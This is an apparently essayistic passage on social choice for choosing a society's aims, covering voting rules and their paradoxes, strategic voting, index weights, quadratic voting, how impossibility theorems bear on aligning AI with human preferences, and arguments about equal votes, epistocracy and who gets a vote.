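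There are many usable rules, but they disagree. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, adapted here so that the options are the three aims. Four voters rank G > H > N, four G > N > H, nine H > N > G, four N > G > H and two N > H > G. The table shows the results under three well-known rules.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for a first place, one for a second | Nature wins with 25 points, against 24 for health and 20 for growth |
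| Instant runoff | Drop the aim with the fewest first places and transfer its votes | Nature goes out, then growth beats health by 12 to 11 |
| Ranked pairs | If there is a cycle, ignore its narrowest majority | Health wins, because growth's one-vote lead over it is the narrowest |

The same ballots can therefore make any of the three aims the national priority. Some rules don't always choose a single winner. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (2020) defends a rule called Split Cycle, which cancels the narrowest win in every cycle and always leaves at least one option undefeated. In the cycle of three equal groups, all the margins are the same, so Split Cycle would cancel all three wins and report a three-way tie, which seems to reflect the ballots accurately.

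A society that votes on its aims must first choose a voting rule, preferably before anyone knows how people will vote. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) point out that people care about how a decision is made as well as its outcome, and that the standard conditions capture only some of those concerns. In one of their examples, a researcher wants a conference to choose its best paper by a simple vote, but doesn't care which rule is used if her own paper wins. Politicians similarly care less about the electoral system when they win.

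### Strategic voting

So far everyone has voted honestly. With the same three equal groups, suppose parliament first compares growth with health, then puts the winner against nature. If everyone votes honestly, growth beats health but loses to nature, which is the growth group's last choice. If the growth group instead votes for health in the first round, health wins both rounds and the group gets its second choice.

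The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that this problem is general. Under any rule that picks a single winner from ranked ballots without using chance, a voter can sometimes do better by misreporting her ranking, provided that at least three options can win and no voter is a dictator. Gibbard also proved a broader version for grades and other kinds of ballot, where the best vote sometimes depends on how others are voting. Grading is therefore still subject to this result, although it avoids Arrow's theorem.

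When critics told the French mathematician Borda that voters could manipulate his voting method, he is said to have replied that he intended it for honest people. Tactical voting matters more when choosing a society's objectives than when choosing a president. An election still produces a president if people vote tactically, but a list of national priorities compiled from tactical votes may not describe what anyone wants.

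The theorem doesn't show that opportunities to manipulate are common or easy to spot. In the 23-voter example, two of the nine voters who rank H > N > G could make health win the Borda count by moving nature to the bottom of their ballots. But they would have to know that the race was that close, and if many others did the same, growth, their last choice, could win.

There are also two ways to avoid this problem. One is for the government to draw a single ballot at random and follow it. Nobody then gains by lying, and every voter has an equal chance of deciding. But an aim that 1% of voters favour would have a 1% chance of becoming the country's objective, and Gibbard himself thought the method left too much to chance. The other is to limit the question to one on which people's preferences follow a simpler pattern.

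### How often majorities go in circles

Real elections almost never produce cycles. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, counted the elections in which no candidate would beat every rival head to head. They found 2 among 538 American ranked-choice elections, 14 among 1,070 Scottish council elections and none among 328 Australian elections. In one of the American cases, a 2021 Minneapolis city council race, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. Worlobah won the seat under instant runoff. The other American case was a 2022 Oakland school board race, where one of the three margins was only 46 votes.

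Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys taken after 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated the parties or candidates. They found one cycle, in Peru's 2011 presidential election, and it disappeared when they weighted the sample to match how people had actually voted. Only 0.06% of all possible sets of three parties or candidates formed a cycle.

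In a cycle of three equal groups, each aim is the last choice of a third of voters. Most voters judge parties largely by how far they are from the voter's own position on a left-right scale, so few people rank the middle party last, and a cycle can hardly form. Even very close results don't produce one. In a survey on the 2017 Dutch election, tiny margins separated three parties, but a cycle would have required many more people to hold one particular ranking that only about 5% of respondents held.

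A rule can fail in a more ordinary way by passing over an option that would beat each of the others one to one. Todd and Volić note that Nick Begich would have beaten each of his two rivals this way in Alaska's special election for Congress in August 2022, but he was eliminated first because he had the fewest first-choice votes. According to Barbaro and Kurella, the Dutch party D66 would also have beaten every rival in 2010, 2017 and 2021, though it received only between 7% and 15% of the vote.

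Votes on aims may not avoid cycles as reliably as elections do. Growth, health and nature don't line up on a familiar scale, as parties and candidates do, and Barbaro and Kurella note that theory predicts more cycles when people decide several issues at once. In 22,309 small online polls on varied questions, Todd and Volić found no overall winner 26% of the time, although some of those cases must be ties because many polls had few voters. Evidence from elections therefore gives good support for electing people by vote but only weak support for ranking national priorities that way.

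### Voting on the weights of an index

A country could avoid ranking its aims by giving each of them a weight. The national score would then be

S = w₁ × growth + w₂ × health + w₃ × nature, with weights that add up to 1.

Hanson thought citizens might be able to state such weights in a survey. The OECD's Better Life Index website already lets visitors set their own weights for eleven topics, such as housing and education, though no government acts on the answers.

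Majority voting works very well when only one number is in dispute. Suppose five voters want to charge $0, $50, $120, $190 and $340 for a ton of carbon dioxide, and each likes a price less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The middle figure, $120, beats any other price in a majority vote. Against $190, for instance, the three voters who want $120 or less support it. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences never produce a cycle and the median voter's favourite always wins.

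The median also gives voters no reason to lie about what they want. If the voter who wants $340 claims to want $1,000, the median stays at $120, and a claim below $120 could only lower it. An average is much easier to manipulate, since her claim of $1,000 would raise it from $140 to $272. But the median, like majority rule, isn't affected by how much anyone cares.

With three weights, taking the median of each one can fail. Suppose three groups each want all the weight on their own aim (growth, health or nature), so the ballots are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median for every aim is then 0, so no aim gets any weight. Majority votes between complete sets of weights don't work either. The growth and health groups would vote for (0.5, 0.5, 0) over equal thirds, the growth and nature groups would then vote for (0.6, 0, 0.4) over that, and so on without end.

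Less extreme ballots cause smaller problems. Suppose the growth group wants percentages of (60, 30, 10) for growth, health and nature, the health group wants (10, 60, 30) and the nature group wants (30, 10, 60). The median for each aim is 30, so the medians add up to only 90. A government could scale them up to a third each, but then a group can again gain by lying. If the growth group claims to want only 26% for health, the scaled result becomes about (35, 30, 35), and the gaps between the result and what the group really wants add up to 50 points instead of 53.

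In 2019 the computer scientists Rupert Freeman, David Pennock, Dominik Peters and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan published a family of rules that solve this problem. They used an idea from the economist Hervé Moulin, who had added "phantom" ballots, which belong to no real voter, to the real ones before taking a median. One of their rules works like this for three voters:

1. For each aim, add four phantom ballots to the three real ones, with the values 0, t, 2t and 3t (or 1, if that is smaller).
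2. Take the median of the seven numbers.
3. Start with t at zero and raise it until the three medians add up to 1.

With the extreme ballots, each aim has the numbers 0, 0 and 1 from the voters and 0, t, 2t and 3t from the phantoms. The median is t, so the three medians add up to 1 when t is a third, and each aim gets a third of the weight. When each voter wants all the weight on a single aim, this rule always gives each aim a weight equal to the share of voters who support it. The milder ballots also give each aim a third, and the growth group's false claim about health no longer changes the result.

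Freeman and his colleagues proved that nobody can gain by lying under these rules if people judge a result by the sum of its distances from their ideal weights. Misreporting a weight can only push that median away from what the voter wants. The lie may also change t, which can help her on other aims, but the help never exceeds the harm.

That condition about distances is a real limitation. Someone might care more about the ratio between health and nature than about either weight, perhaps because she thinks health spending is wasted where the air is dirty. The economist Lin Zhou proved in 1991 that if a rule must handle a wide enough range of such preferences, and the possible results don't all lie along a single line, only a dictatorship always rewards honesty. The units matter too. If statisticians double the scale on which they report health, they double its effect on the score without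 a vote, so whoever defines the scales must fix them before citizens choose the weights.

### Adding up intensities

Arrow considered only rules that use people's rankings of the options. If a government also knew how strongly people felt about each option, and could compare one person's feelings with another's, it could add up the scores for each option and choose the one with the highest total. These totals always give a consistent ranking. Suppose the three groups feel as follows, on a scale from 0 to 10.

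| | Growth | Health | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth group | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Health group | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Nature group | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 18 | 13 |

These are the same rankings that produced the cycle, but health now clearly comes first, mainly because the growth group likes it nearly as much as growth.

Numbers like these can be worked out from choices between gambles. If the growth group is equally happy with health for certain or a gamble with an 80% chance of growth and a 20% chance of nature, health is worth 8 to it on a scale where growth is worth 10 and nature 0. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the probability-weighted average of such numbers, which economists call utilities.

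The economist John Harsanyi used this result in 1955 to argue for adding utilities up. His theorem assumes that each person's preferences between gambles are consistent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, that society's preferences are too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

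W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ (plus a constant that makes no difference).

If society must also prefer one gamble to another whenever at least one person does and nobody has the opposite preference, it can choose weights that are all positive. The result is striking because none of the assumptions involves adding up utilities. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights. Harsanyi thought they should be equal, as they would be for someone who imagined having an equal chance of being anybody. Weighting people equally requires measuring everyone's utility on the same scale.

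Arrow wrote that utility was "a psychic magnitude" in one person's mind, and he saw no meaning in adding it to another's. In the example, suppose the nature group feels everything twice as strongly as the others, so that its numbers should be 4, 0 and 20. Nature's total then rises to 23 and overtakes health's. The nature group would still rank the aims the same way and accept the same gambles, so we can't tell from its ranking or its choices between gambles whether to double its numbers.

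People make such comparisons all the time, as when a nurse decides which of two patients is in more pain. Rough comparisons often suffice. In the example, health stays in first place unless the nature group's feelings count for at least one and a half times as much as everyone else's, so a government with good reason to think the groups' feelings were similar could choose health without measuring them precisely.

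Others object to adding utilities at all. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that if two people would benefit equally from something only one can have, tossing a coin for it is fairer than just giving it to one of them. A sum of utilities treats both options as equally good. This makes it harder to accept Harsanyi's assumption that society should handle gambles exactly as a consistent individual does.

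### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed with the mathematician Steven Lalley and others, is meant to reveal how strongly people care about each question by making them pay for votes. Casting v votes on one question costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9.

The square is there for a reason. Suppose winning is worth u to a voter, and each vote she casts raises the chance of winning by p. Casting v votes then brings her an expected benefit of upv. If a credit is worth c to her, the votes cost her cv². The difference between the two is greatest when

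v = up / 2c.

If p and c are the same for everyone, each person's votes are proportional to u, so adding up the votes adds up the intensities. If v votes cost cv, anyone who found one vote worth buying would buy as many as they could, and everyone else would buy none, so the people who cared most would decide everything. If v votes cost cv³, the number a person bought would rise only with the square root of u, and strong feelings would count for too little.

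Suppose 60 people mildly favour a new road, and each spends 1 credit to cast one vote. Another 40 people, who live along the route, oppose it and care three times as much, so each spends 9 credits to cast three votes. The road loses by 120 votes to 60, even though most people favour it. This is the better result if the votes reflect how much people stand to gain or lose. But strong feelings don't always deserve extra weight. The same rule would help 40 bigots who badly wanted to close a mosque against 60 people who mildly opposed closing it.

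The best-known use in government was in Colorado, where in 2019 the Democrats in the state's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to decide which of 107 bills they most wanted to fund. Each legislator had 100 credits, enough for ten votes on one bill or five votes on each of four. A bill on equal pay for women came first with 60 votes. The exercise showed that politicians could use the method to set priorities. But the voters were all colleagues from one party, and nobody tried another rule for comparison, so it doesn't show that quadratic voting chose better.

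Later uses have also been modest. Taiwan has let the public use the method to help choose projects in its Presidential Hackathon, a yearly contest for ideas to improve public services. Volt, a pan-European party, used it in Germany in 2022 to ask members which topics they most wanted in the manifesto, which is close to a vote on aims.

David Quarfoot and colleagues found in 2017 that many people chose the extremes on issue after issue on an ordinary survey scale, whereas quadratic voting led people to spread out their answers. Ti-Chung Cheng and colleagues found in 2021 that when people had enough credits, their quadratic votes matched how they later divided real donations more closely than their answers on an ordinary scale did. Both results suggest that having to divide limited credits among issues makes people think about what matters most to them.

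The economists Alessandra Casella and Luis Sanchez tested quadratic voting on Californians' opinions of four proposals for the 2016 state ballot. It sometimes let a minority win, and they estimated that it left people better off in total than majority voting would have. They found the same for storable votes, a simpler system in which people can save votes on one question to cast more on another. The quadratic rule may therefore matter less than letting people show which questions they care about.

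### Collusion, false identities and wealth

Because the credits required rise with the square of the votes a person casts on a bill, spreading the votes among many people takes fewer credits, which rewards groups that coordinate. Suppose two Colorado legislators have 100 credits each and different favourite bills. Acting alone, each can give ten votes to her own. If they agree to spend 50 credits on each bill, each legislator casts about seven votes per bill, and both bills get about 14. In a group of k legislators with k favourite bills, splitting credits equally multiplies the votes for each bill by the square root of k, so a disciplined group of 25 would give every bill 50 votes instead of ten.

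False identities work even better, because someone who registers four times gets four lots of 100 credits and can cast 40 votes for one bill instead of ten. Gitcoin, which distributes grants to software projects using a related formula, has had to work hard to detect fake accounts.

Governments can check identities much better than websites, since they already keep registers of voters. Secret ballots help against collusion because voters can't prove they kept their side of a bargain, though friends or party colleagues may trust each other anyway. Weyl and others have also proposed giving less weight to votes from people with close social ties. That would weaken conspiracies, but also real communities, such as a village that agrees about its river. Somebody would also need to collect data on who knows whom.

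Wealth is a deeper problem, because it affects what a credit measures. In the original proposal, people paid for votes with money, and the organisers shared out the proceeds equally. Lalley and Weyl proved that, under their assumptions, this comes close to maximising total benefit, measured in dollars, in large populations. But a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Someone who would pay ten times as much as her poorer neighbour for the same improvement in her life would cast ten times as many votes.

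Giving everyone the same number of credits, and banning people from selling them, removes this advantage and fits the moral case for equal votes. But then credits no longer measure how strongly one person feels compared with another. Suppose each member of the three groups in the earlier table has 100 credits and casts votes in proportion to her feelings. Three members, one from each group, then give health a total of about 16 votes, nature 13 and growth 10. If the nature group feels everything twice as strongly, the result is the same, because its members still have only 100 credits each. Equal credits show what each person cares about most, but using them assumes that everyone cares about public questions equally in total.

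People may also spend credits tactically. A voter who is sure that health will win has no reason to spend credits on it, even if she cares about it most. A low score for health could then mean either that nobody wanted it or that everybody expected it to win. This would be a serious fault in a national index. The phantom-ballot rules avoid it, but they ignore how strongly people feel. Quadratic voting seems better suited to choosing among many separate proposals than to setting the weights of an index.

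### Impossibility theorems applied to AI

AI developers also have to combine many people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, people compare pairs of answers from a model. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When people disagree, the scores combine their preferences whether or not the developer has chosen a rule for doing so.

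Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that scores can reproduce the majority's preferences among a set of answers only if those preferences contain no cycle. If three answers divided people as growth, health and nature do, the first would need a higher score than the second, the second than the third, and the third than the first, which is impossible. Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that when people's rankings are partly random, as specified in their model, a cycle somewhere among the possible answers becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows.

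The proofs by Liu and colleagues are sound, but their claim that reward-based methods cannot fully align AI with human preferences depends on two further assumptions. The first is that real preferences resemble the random model. Elections with few candidates produce hardly any cycles because people's preferences have a common structure, and opinions about a chatbot's answers may have one too. The second is that any cycle matters. A single cycle among thousands of answers might involve only bad ones, although Liu and colleagues also prove that, in their model, an answer that beats all others becomes increasingly unlikely.

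The other assumption is that the goal is to match every majority. For someone who agrees with Harsanyi, the goal is the largest total of utilities, and a reward model can use those totals as scores. Health's 18 points against 13 and 12 would work as scores even though the three groups' majority preferences form a cycle. A more serious difficulty is that asking people which of two answers they prefer reveals little about how strongly they prefer it. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that when people with different preferences supply the comparisons, standard training in effect ranks answers by something like a Borda count, so developers may be using an eighteenth-century voting rule without having chosen it.

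Liu and colleagues also study a method that trains a model, without using scores, to give answers that people would prefer to a rival model's. When no answer beats all the others, the model learns to vary its answers. If the preferences of three equal groups formed a cycle, each group would get its favourite a third of the time. That might suit a chatbot discussing a contested question, but a government can't easily change its priorities from one day to the next.

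Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, makes the boldest claim, that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". He first argues from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule lets people train an AI democratically. The theorem shows that no rule can meet all five of its conditions, but as Conitzer and colleagues explain, many reasonable rules remain if the independence condition is dropped. Having several rules to choose from is a reason for developers to say which one they use, as Mishra recommends, but it doesn't make the task impossible.

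He then uses the economist Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem that no rule can always both respect unanimous preferences and let at least two people each decide some private matter, such as the colour of their own walls. In Mishra's illustration, two people judge three statements about a political party, but the rankings he gives them produce no conflict. Respecting each person's right leads to the statement that the party is not fascist, and there is no other statement that both people prefer to it.

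Sen's theorem is correct, but the conflict it describes arises when people have strong preferences about each other's private affairs. An AI system can often avoid this conflict by giving different users different answers, much as people can each choose the color of their own walls. Mishra also recommends building models for particular groups. He is right that no single model can satisfy every user in every respect, but this follows from the fact that people disagree.

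How much these theorems matter depends on whom the AI serves. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it takes account of everyone it affects. Arrow's theorem is not an obstacle to direct alignment with a single operator, since there is only one set of preferences. For social alignment, Korinek and Balwit accept that a complete ranking of outcomes is unattainable in practice and propose using a partial one, which leaves some outcomes unranked. An AI system could act where the partial ranking is clear, but people would still have to decide the rest.

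## Who gets a vote, and whether votes should be equal

Before an aggregation rule can combine preferences, someone has to decide whose to include and how much each person's should count. Most of the rules in the last section give all voters the same weight, as democracies do in law. Equal weighting needs a defence, because voters differ greatly in how much they know and how much they stand to lose, and many of the people a decision affects have no vote.

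### The argument from equality

One defence doesn't depend on voters choosing well. It has five steps:

1. The members of a society have to live under common laws.
2. They disagree about what those laws should aim at, and the disagreement survives honest argument among informed people.
3. Nobody has an authority to settle it that all the others accept.
4. Anyone who takes a larger share of the decision therefore treats other people as less than equals, without a reason they could accept.
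5. So everyone should have an equal say.

The philosopher Peter Singer saw equal voting as a compromise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that anyone who insists on their own plan for a shared life is in effect claiming to be dictator, and that with equal votes everyone gives up that claim to the same extent.

Philosophers disagree about why the fourth step is true. Jeremy Waldron (2006) argues in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* that the reason is respect for people's opinions. He imagines a citizen who disagrees with a decision about rights and asks of those who made it, "Why them? Why not me?" Millions of others could ask the same, so he would give each of them the greatest say compatible with an equal say for everyone else. He thinks majority rule does this. It is also neutral between the options, whereas a rule requiring two-thirds support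 favours leaving things as they are. Waldron accepts one limit, which is that people in an overcrowded lifeboat shouldn't vote on who goes overboard, though they may vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws.

Thomas Christiano, who would have citizens choose aims and leave the means to legislators, argues that a society should advance everyone's interests equally. But people understand their own interests better than other people's and tend to play down needs unlike their own. A ruling group would therefore probably give everyone else's interests too little weight, even if it meant well, and nobody could check its claim to be fair. An equal vote is a form of equal treatment that everyone can see. This version bears most directly on the value problem, because choosing a society's aims requires people to weigh their own interests against other people's, and Christiano expects them to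 be biased when they do.

Niko Kolodny is concerned with social rank. He argues that the state's power to use force usually determines who gets other kinds of power, so people with more control over it become the superiors of those with less. On his view, unequal votes would be objectionable even if the people with more votes used them kindly.

People also disagree about procedures. If every disagreement called for a vote, they would first have to vote on whether to vote, and so on without end. Christiano stops this regress by treating equality as a principle that no majority may overturn, which also means a majority can't take away other people's votes. But someone who believes priests should rule doesn't accept that principle, so the argument is less neutral between people's values than it first appears.

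### Why not draw lots?

Equality alone doesn't require majority rule. Eisgruber (2012), in *Democracy and Disagreement*, asks how "equal respect" leads to "majoritarian legislatures". Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, points out that lottery voting, the random ballot that the last section considered as a cure for tactical voting, treats people as equally as majority rule does. Kolodny's argument doesn't require voting at all, because he accepts that people would still be social equals if none of them had any influence and chance settled everything.

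Waldron has a partial answer, because he wants each person's say to be as large as possible as well as equal. Suppose 10,001 people choose between two options. In a lottery, each has a 0.01% chance of deciding the result. Under majority rule, a voter decides the result when the other 10,000 split evenly. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, this happens about 0.8% of the time, which is 80 times as often. But if each is 55% likely to vote for the first option, an even split is practically impossible, while everyone's chance in the lottery is still 0.01%. Majority rule therefore gives people a larger say than a lottery does when opinion is closely divided, but it gives a permanent minority almost none.

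Majority rule also pleases more people than a lottery. If opinion divides 60 to 40, the majority's choice satisfies 60% of voters, while a lottery satisfies 52% on average (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The philosopher David Estlund argues that democracy must do better than chance, since otherwise a coin toss would be just as good. If he is right, as he seems to be, the case for voting depends partly on its results.

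In *Ruling together*, Kapelner (2021) concludes that arguments from equality support only a weak commitment to democracy. He argues that democracy is valuable because citizens work together to secure justice for one another, which they can't do if chance or an expert decides for them. This may explain why people care about taking part, though one vote among millions does very little for anyone.

### The view that only results matter

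Richard Arneson regards any form of government as a tool. In *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes* (2019), he imagines five strangers roped together on a steep mountain. Three are experienced climbers, and the other two, who know nothing about mountains, demand an equal say in choosing the route. Arneson thinks the three should decide, because nobody has a right to take part in decisions if their participation makes the decisions worse and endangers others. He gives the same answer even if the worst risk is broken bones or a freezing night.

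But all five climbers want to get down safely, so they disagree only about how to do it. Suppose instead that one of them has hurt her leg, and they must decide how much extra danger to accept for her sake. The experienced climbers can estimate the danger better, but their skill doesn't make them better judges of how much danger the others should accept. It would be hard to justify ignoring the two beginners on that question.

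Arneson could reply that whoever is most likely to find the right balance should decide. That may be true, but people who disagree about the right balance will also disagree about who is good at finding it. He deliberately leaves open which moral standard should judge results, and a society choosing its objectives is choosing that standard. His view seriously challenges equal votes on policies, but it does little to help a society decide who should choose its objectives.

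### More power for people who know more

Estlund, who coined the word epistocracy, opposes the idea but thinks democrats should take seriously the possibility that they have no good answer to it. Its supporters start from the evidence of voter ignorance and propose several quite different systems.

Mill wanted educated people to have extra votes. In 1859 he suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, three for a foreman, five or six for a lawyer or doctor, and at least as many for a university graduate. He later added that anyone should be able to earn extra votes by examination, and that the educated should never have enough to outvote everyone else. Belgium tried something similar between 1893 and 1919. Every man over 25 had one vote, and men could have up to two more for education, property or being a taxpaying head of a family. Many workers saw the system as rule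 by the rich, and workers held a general strike against it in 1913. British graduates could vote a second time, for university members of parliament, until a 1948 law ended the practice.

Jason Brennan, the critic of values-only voting, has defended a competence test for voters. Citizens would have to pass an exam on basic political facts and social science before voting, much as drivers have to pass a test before driving.

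The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* describes the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra's proposal for an "enfranchisement lottery". Candidates campaign as usual without knowing who will vote. Just before the election, a lottery selects a random sample of the public. These people meet in small groups to study the candidates and the issues, and only those who complete this process may vote. Everyone has the same chance of being selected, so the method avoids favouring a social class, at least if people from all classes accept the invitation.

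### Estimating how an informed public would vote

Brennan has also supported a method that excludes nobody. It adapts a technique that the political scientist Scott Althaus and others developed for studying surveys:

1. Everyone votes on a policy, answers a short factual quiz, and gives details such as age, income, sex and region.
2. Statisticians estimate how support for the policy varies with quiz scores among people of each kind.
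3. They use this to estimate how likely each person would be to support the policy with a perfect score, leaving everything else about that person unchanged.
4. They average these estimates over the whole population, counting each person once.
5. The government adopts the policy if the average is above half.

Suppose half the population is rural and half urban, both groups average 4 out of 10 on a test, and the policy is a carbon tax. Support among rural people is 20% plus 2 percentage points for each correct answer, and among urban people it is 30% plus 5 points for each. Current support is 28% in the countryside and 50% in the cities, or 39% overall, so the tax fails. If everyone had a perfect score, estimated support would rise to 40% and 80%, or 60% overall, and the tax would pass. If only people with perfect scores could vote, and nine in ten of them lived in cities, support would be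 76%. The 60% estimate avoids this distortion because it still counts rural people as half the population.

Althaus applied the technique to American surveys and found that on many issues an informed public would hold noticeably different views, sometimes with a different majority. But the third step assumes that uninformed people who learned more would think like the informed people who otherwise resemble them. Perhaps rural people who read about climate policy already cared more about the environment, and teaching their neighbours the same facts might change nothing. The method also gives great influence to whoever scores well in a poorly informed group, so a party could shift the estimated opinion of millions by coaching a few hundred rural supporters for the quiz.

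### Estlund's objections and Brennan's replies

Estlund's first objection is that expertise doesn't confer authority. He replies to the expert who claims a right to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor usually knows more than her patient but still needs consent to operate. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that all reasonable people could accept, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are.

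Brennan answers that epistocracy can rest on the claim that incompetence takes away a right to rule, without assuming that knowledge gives anyone that right. He thinks citizens may object to the choices of ignorant voters just as a defendant may object to a verdict from jurors who ignored the evidence, since both groups impose their decisions on others. This is a good reply when there is evidence that bears on the choice. But courts call jurors at random and make them hear the case, rather than choosing them by test scores, so the comparison supports López-Guerra's proposal better than Brennan's exam.

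The other objection is that people who pass would be unrepresentative. Brennan's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on voting reports that in the United States, white people, men, the middle-aged and people with high incomes score better on basic political knowledge. Estlund adds that the educated may share unnoticed biases, which statisticians can't correct for.

Brennan replies that most people vote for what they think is in the national interest, so a richer and whiter electorate wouldn't simply serve itself. He also doubts that poor voters can protect their interests if they don't know which policies would help them. But people who want what is best for the country can still underrate problems they have never had.

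Some historical evidence supports the objection. Black Americans secured many more public benefits after 1965, when federal law restored their voting rights in the South. The economist Grant Miller found that child mortality fell by 8% to 15% after American states gave women the vote. Before 1965, Southern officials used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, often in places where segregated schools had given them a poor education. Brennan thinks that past dishonest tests don't rule out an honest one. But whoever writes the test can influence who wins the election, which gives political groups an obvious reason to try to control it.

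### Testing people on their values

A voting exam needs an answer key. Examiners can look up the unemployment rate, but they have only their own opinion on how much growth to give up for cleaner air. Taking votes away from people who disagreed with that opinion would decide the question before anyone voted.

An exam could cover facts that people need to weigh aims sensibly, such as how much pollution shortens lives. It could also check whether someone's answers are consistent, though moral philosophers may do no better on this than other people. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which philosophers, including specialists in ethics, read moral dilemmas affected their judgments at least as much as it affected other people's. A consistency test also wouldn't exclude cruel people, who can be perfectly consistent.

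Philosophers know arguments that most voters have never considered, and hearing them might change some people's aims for the better. That is a reason to present those arguments to voters, but it doesn't show that anyone understands values well enough to justify extra votes. The case for epistocracy is therefore much weaker for choosing aims than for choosing policies.

### Majorities that always win

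Equal votes can let a majority harm a minority. Waldron thinks people use the phrase "tyranny of the majority" too freely, because losing a vote about rights is different from losing one's rights. He distinguishes the people who lose the vote from the people whose rights are at stake. Someone on the losing side may have opposed a law that harms only others, or may be wrong about what her own rights are. He worries most when the two groups coincide, as when white legislators vote for white privilege and outvote the Black legislators who oppose it. He expects this to be unusual in a society where most people care about everyone's rights.

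Arneson's counterexample is Northern Ireland in the mid-twentieth century, which he imagines with full voting rights for Catholics and a permanent Protestant majority that votes to subordinate them. In reality, votes there weren't fully equal. Until the late 1960s, local elections excluded many adults who weren't householders and gave some companies extra votes. In Derry in 1967, ward boundaries packed most Catholics into one ward, so 14,429 Catholic voters had eight councillors and 8,781 Protestant voters had twelve. Fairer votes would have ended some of the abuse. But the Unionists, whom most Protestants supported, also won every election to the regional parliament, in which nearly every adult could vote, from 1921 until Britain suspended it in 1972. That majority kept the local rules in place for so long.

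The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey would give people more votes on questions where they have more at stake. Suppose option A would make a person better off than option B by an amount s, which is negative if she would lose. If she has as many votes as the size of s and votes for her own interests, she adds s to A's lead. A's total lead is then

s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ,

which is everyone's gains minus everyone's losses. The option with the larger total benefit wins, and majority cycles disappear, as they did when the last section added up intensities.

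If votes were weighted by each person's stake in the outcome, a small group that stood to lose a lot could defeat a large one that stood to gain a little. But someone would have to measure the stakes before each vote, and lobbies would fight over the measurements. Personal stakes would also be the wrong basis for the weights when people voted for the common good instead of their own interests. Most democracies instead use constitutional rights to prevent an ordinary majority from deciding some questions.

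### People who are affected but cannot vote

People who are denied a vote can also ask "Why not me?", as Waldron's citizen does. Most democracies exclude children and foreign residents, and many exclude some prisoners, while often allowing citizens who have lived abroad for decades to vote. An alternative is to give a say to everyone affected by a decision. The political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out that this can be circular, because who is affected can depend on the result. For example, if Britain voted on giving 5% of its GDP to its former colonies in Africa, people there would be affected only if the proposal passed. Including everyone who might be affected avoids this problem, but it would give much of the world a vote in American presidential elections.

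Some extensions of the vote are easier, such as New Zealand's decision to let permanent residents vote in national elections, in place since 1975. Governments can also count the losses of people abroad without giving them votes. The Biden administration did this when it included foreign damage in its estimate of the harm from carbon emissions, but the people affected abroad could not vote to defend that choice.

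Children will live with the effects of today's decisions for longer than anyone else now alive. The demographer Paul Demeny proposed in 1986 that parents should cast votes for them, with half a vote for each parent. Members of the German parliament put forward similar plans in 2003 and 2008 without success, and Hungary's governing party considered giving mothers an extra vote in 2011 but dropped the idea. No country has tried this nationally, so nobody knows how parents would use the votes. Using British survey data, Gregory Thomas and colleagues found that having a first child did little to make people behave in more environmentally friendly ways, which gives some reason to doubt that parents would vote with their children's future in mind. Teenagers could also cast their own votes. Austria lowered its voting age to 16 in 2007, and Markus Wagner and colleagues found that voters under 18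 chose parties that matched their views about as well as older voters did.

Another proposal is to give younger adults more votes, because they will live with the results for longer. The philosopher William MacAskill has suggested six votes for people aged 18 to 27, five for those aged 28 to 37, and so on down to one for people over 67. Everyone who lived to old age would have the same total influence over their lifetime, which partly answers the complaint that the system treats people unequally. Weighting votes by age might well change results, since Gabriel Ahlfeldt and colleagues found in a study of 305 Swiss referendums that people tended to vote for what suited their stage of life. But a voter who is 20 today will probably be dead by 2100, so age-weighted votes would do little for people born in the next century.

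People not yet born can only be represented by someone else. In 2001 Israel's parliament appointed a Commissioner for Future Generations, who could delay bills by asking for time to comment on them. It didn't replace him when his term ended in 2006, and later abolished the post. Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007 and reduced the post to a deputy's in 2012. Since 2016 Wales has had a commissioner who can review and advise public bodies but can't overrule them. The first, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the Welsh first minister cancelled it, citing its cost and its effect on the environment. He might have done so without her advice. These offices can draw attention to long-term harm, but they last only as long as present voters and politicians want them.

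Having one member of a group speak for future generations may also help. In a Japanese experiment that Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues published in 2017, groups of three chose between taking more money and leaving more for later groups. Only 28% of ordinary groups left more, compared with 60% of groups with such a member. Real politics involves larger sacrifices, and a representative of the future would face organised opposition.

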